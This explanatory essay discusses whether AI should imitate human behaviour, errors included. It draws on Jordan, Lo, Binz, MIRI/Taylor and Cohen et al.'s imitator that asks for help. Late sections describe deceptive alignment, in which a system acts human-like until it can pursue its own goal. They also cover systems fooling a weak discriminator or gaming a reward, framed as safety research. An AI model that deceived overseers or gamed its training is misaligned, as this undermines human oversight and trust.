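Michael Jordan, whose 2019 essay named human-imitative AI, thinks it is a worthy scientific aim but the wrong main goal for engineers. One of his reasons is that people are bad at some of the jobs such AI would do. In a huge data set, they tend to find patterns in chance results and confuse correlation with causation. Human minds didn't evolve to handle such data, or to make decisions for millions of people at once.

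Another reason is that many failures don't happen inside anyone's head. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), a blog post about the essay, quotes Jordan's main example. When his wife was pregnant, a geneticist saw white spots on an ultrasound scan and told the couple that the risk of Down syndrome had risen to 1 in 20. The follow-up test had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the link between spots and the syndrome to a British study from a decade earlier, which had used a lower-resolution scanner. He told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise from the sharper machine. She replied that this explained why diagnoses had gone up when the machine arrived.

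A perfect imitation of the geneticist would have given the same warning, and could have given it in thousands of hospitals. No one had checked where the number came from and whether it still applied.

Jordan's alternative model of intelligence is a market. In most cities, nearly every restaurant gets the ingredients it needs every day, although each buyer and seller knows only a small part of what is going on. He contrasts this with an app that recommends the quickest road to the airport. The app helps if a few drivers use it, but if thousands do, it sends them all down the same road and causes a jam. Jordan would let drivers who are in a hurry pay more for the faster road, so the app wouldn't have to infer what each driver wants.

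A market is still subject to human error. Drivers have to judge what ten minutes are worth to them, and arbitrary numbers can influence what people are willing to pay, as the experiment with social security numbers showed. Jordan's proposal limits the damage by making each judgement small and leaving it to the person concerned, but it doesn't remove the bias.

Jordan and six co-authors later extended the argument to politics in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021). They criticise the dominant vision of AI for pursuing "artificial metrics of human replication" instead of adding to what people can do together, and argue that it tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

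### Recycled intelligence and artificial stupidity

In one of the 11 comments the journal published on Jordan's essay, the statistician David Donoho calls most current AI "recycled intelligence" because it reuses recorded human decisions. He accepts that recycled decisions can be better than the originals, since a machine doesn't get tired or act on impulse, but warns that they may be systematically wrong.

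The shoppers' guesses at the price of the jacket, which had a mean squared error of 6.56, show both effects. A machine that always answered with the average guess would have an error of 2.56, because averaging removes the noise. More data from the same shoppers would never reduce the error below 2.56, because the bias would remain.

Brendan McCord defended imitation by arguing that it is hard to imagine learning from any intelligence other than the brain. Jordan's example of the market is a fair answer. The financial economist Andrew Lo made a stronger reply, that machines have to work with people, so their designers need to model human weaknesses. His *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity* applies this to automated investment advice, where smarter algorithms can't yet stop customers from making bad decisions.

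Suppose an adviser can put a customer's £10,000 into either of two funds for ten years. The risky fund will grow to £20,000 for customers who keep it through a crash, but those who panic and sell will end up with £9,000. The steady fund will grow to £15,000, and nobody will sell it early. If customers never panicked, the risky fund would be better by £5,000. If more than about 45% of them panic, the steady fund is better on average. In that case, an adviser that assumes customers are rational will recommend the wrong fund, even if it predicts both funds' returns correctly.

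Jordan answered that Lo was describing intelligence augmentation, technology that helps people think, and joked that it could be called "stupidity mitigation". He added that modelling human weaknesses is not the best path for a system that is supposed to avoid them. The two positions are compatible because the adviser has to predict panic accurately without panicking itself. Lo's argument therefore supports research on human error, but not building machines that make the same errors.

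### Simulated patients, pupils and citizens

Some AI systems do need to reproduce human errors. Binz and colleagues suggest using a faithful simulator of human behaviour to train psychiatrists on difficult cases, plan lessons around how pupils learn, and forecast how people will respond to a proposed government policy.

In each of these cases, the errors have to occur in the right proportions. Suppose real patients with a certain condition reject a helpful suggestion 40% of the time. A trainee psychiatrist who practises on simulated patients that reject it 5% of the time will be unprepared for the clinic. One whose simulated patients reject it 95% of the time may give up on an approach that works more often than not.

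A teacher with one spare lesson faces a similar problem. If 60% of the class add successive discounts together and 30% believe that a 20% rise cancels a 20% cut, the lesson should probably be about discounts. A simulator that made both errors too rarely could still point to the right lesson, as long as it made the discount error more often. But training for correct answers could remove the better-known discount error and leave the more obscure one, and the teacher would then choose the wrong lesson.

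The absolute numbers also matter for policy. If a government plans to fine anyone who misses a tax deadline and a million people have to file, a simulation of perfectly organised citizens predicts no fines. But there will be 50,000 fines if 5% of people forget, and 200,000 if 20% do.

Binz and colleagues present these uses as possibilities, not as things current models can do. No data exist yet on how people respond to a new policy, and models trained on human choices are least reliable on unfamiliar experiments. Simulating a particular patient or pupil is harder still, since personal details barely improved predictions about individuals. An accurate simulator of human error would also carry a risk, because a company could test a million adverts on it and keep the one that misleads people best.

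### Imitating a careful person

Some AI safety researchers are interested in imitation for another reason. A careful person running a power station will make mistakes, but is very unlikely to try to seize control of the national grid. A machine that did only what such a person would do should be just as unlikely to try.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this idea part of a research agenda. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) lists the difficulty of imitating human behaviour among six potential problems with highly capable systems. In the agenda, Taylor (2016) proposes that such a system aim to act as a trusted person would have acted after taking time to think.

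If an AI imitates a trusted person, nobody has to write down everything people value or separate their wishes from their mistakes, which can't be done from behaviour alone. If the imitation succeeds, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had been given the AI's abilities. This assurance is limited, because good judgement in an ordinary job doesn't guarantee good judgement with vastly greater powers.

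Taylor discusses one way to train such a system, similar to an automated version of Turing's test. The system answers questions, a second system tries to tell its answers from a person's, and the first improves by fooling the second. But if the second system can judge grammar but not content, the first will learn only to write grammatical sentences. The target also needs careful wording, since a system that takes it very literally might operate on the trusted person's brain to find out what they would have done.

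### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a mathematical guarantee. It keeps many models of the person it imitates and gives more weight to those that have predicted the person's actions well. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

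For example, suppose someone pays the bill for the jacket, and the imitator has two leading models of her.

| Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £57.60 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pay £56 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Ask her to choose | – | – | 30% |

If the first model is correct, she will pay the wrong amount 10% of the times the imitator asks her. The total probability of a wrong payment is therefore 10% + (30% × 10%) = 13%. As long as the correct model is among the leading ones, no action can be more than 1.3 times as likely as it would be if she paid the bill herself.

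Such ratios can multiply over a long series of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests for help quickly become rarer, and they prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had acted the whole time. Unlike earlier theorems about imitation, theirs doesn't assume that the learner can start again after a disaster.

In one illustration of the method, a simulated travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves when the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The AI imitating the agent starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the time, and no client left.

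The guarantee requires the imitator's starting list of models to include one that matches how the person really behaves. In theory, the list could include every reasonably fast computer program, but searching it would be far too slow. With a shorter list, all the leading models might be wrong about the person in the same way, and the imitator would then act confidently without asking.

Even a perfect imitator repeats the person's own errors. In the example, the imitator gradually learns that the first model is correct, stops asking, and pays the wrong amount 10% of the time forever. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only things she would rarely do.

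### Long tasks and many copies

An ordinary imitator, which never asks for help, has a further problem with long tasks. A single mistake can take it into a situation the person was never in, where it has no examples to follow, so it may make another mistake and drift further away. In a 2010 analysis cited by Cohen and colleagues, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if the imitator errs with probability ε in situations the person would encounter, its expected number of errors over *T* steps can reach about *T*²ε. When the imitator can recover from mistakes, a better training method reduces this to about *T*ε.

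The table gives both limits for an imitator that is right 99.9% of the time.

| Steps in the task | Limit without recovery | Limit with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 errors | 0.01 errors |
| 100 | 10 errors | 0.1 errors |
| 1,000 | 1,000 errors | 1 error |

In the worst case, the imitator could get every step of the longest task wrong, though it would usually do better on real tasks. A record of the person's mistakes also shows how she recovers from them, which is a reason to keep human errors in the training data even for a machine that isn't supposed to make them.

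Running many fast copies of a person also multiplies her mistakes. Suppose a careful person makes 50 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 seriously wrong. She makes such a mistake every 200 days, and her colleagues have time to fix it. A thousand copies, each working 100 times as fast, would make 5 million decisions and 500 serious mistakes a day. If the copies asked for help as often as the imitation travel agent did, the person they imitate would have to answer 200,000 questions a day.

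The copies' mistakes would also be more alike than those of a thousand different people. If she underestimates small risks, they all will, much as Jordan's app sends every driver down the same road. Nobody knows how she would behave after the equivalent of a century of work without rest, or in an office where every colleague was a copy of her. The theorem doesn't help, because it compares the imitator with what would have happened if the person had done the work, which no person could have done.

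A more serious worry is that a very capable system might only appear to imitate. The deceptive alignment argument is that training could produce a system that has its own goal and behaves like a person only until it has a chance to pursue that goal. Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and conclude that all six are flawed.

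The 2021 design offers some protection against a deceptive model. If one of ten leading models gives a harmful action a probability of 99% and the other nine give it 0.01%, the imitator takes that action on its own at most 0.01% of the time and nearly always asks the person instead. Ordinary training lacks this protection because it produces only one network.

### People without their mistakes

One compromise is to copy people but leave out their mistakes. Taylor's target partly does this by giving the trusted person time to think. This works well for the jacket, because almost anyone who sees the sum done properly will agree that the price is £57.60.

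Building an idealised copy of a person works much less well for loss aversion. Ann, who weighs losses twice as much as gains, will usually refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Whether an idealised copy of Ann would accept the bet depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose researchers follow her after real bets and find that losing feels only 1.2 times as bad as winning feels good.

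| What should count | Weight on losses | Value of the bet | Idealised Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | +$25 | Accepts |
| How she feels afterwards | 1.2 | +$15 | Accepts |
| What she chooses | 2 | −$25 | Refuses |

All three copies fit everything the researchers know about her. Measuring her feelings gave the 1.2 but couldn't show that feelings are what should count.

There is a good argument that Ann is making a mistake. If she could take the bet 100 times, she would win $2,500 on average and have only about a 2% chance of losing money overall. She would probably accept all 100 bets together, despite her dislike of losses, yet she turns down each single bet. A good reply is that if she hears the result of every bet, she will experience about 50 losses, and because each loss counts double, the whole series is worth −$2,500 to her. More observations of Ann won't settle whether she should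 judge the bets one at a time or all together, because that is a question about norms.

Giving her time to think doesn't settle the matter either. She might accept the bet after an hour with a financial adviser and refuse it after an hour with a friend who has gone bankrupt, so the designer would have to decide which conversation counts as careful thought. Reflection can also make judgment worse, as it might have for the students who found the wrong argument about Linda more convincing than the right one.

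A designer can still partly idealise human behaviour. The AI could correct arithmetic errors, which people readily admit to, while copying or asking about everything else. The designer has to judge which errors the AI should correct, but for many everyday tasks that judgement will be uncontroversial.

### Systems trained to be right

Developers have mostly chosen correct answers over likeness to people. Binz and colleagues write that most current work on models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is meant to produce useful assistants that give normatively correct responses. This kind of training made the models they tested worse at predicting human behaviour.

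The commercial success of such assistants supports Jordan's view that a machine doesn't have to make human errors to be useful. It also fits Taylor's 2016 concern that imitating an engineer designing a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engine design.

Differences between AI assistants and people are poor evidence that imitation can't work, because the assistants' developers weren't trying to imitate people. Centaur became more like people when its training rewarded human-like behaviour. The assistants also start from imitation, since their base models learn by predicting human text. A developer could keep both versions, using the base model to predict a customer's mistakes and the assistant to give advice.

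The trend also doesn't show that training for correct answers is safer than imitation. Such training depends on someone who can recognise a good answer. The safety proposal was meant partly for cases where nobody can specify a good answer. In those cases, an AI trained to score well might do so in a way that no careful person would consider.

Training for correct answers involves the same choice of norms as idealised imitation. Rewarding the answer £57.60 is uncontroversial, but a developer who rewards a model for advising Ann to take the bet has decided that loss aversion is a mistake, and the model will give the same advice to everyone who asks.
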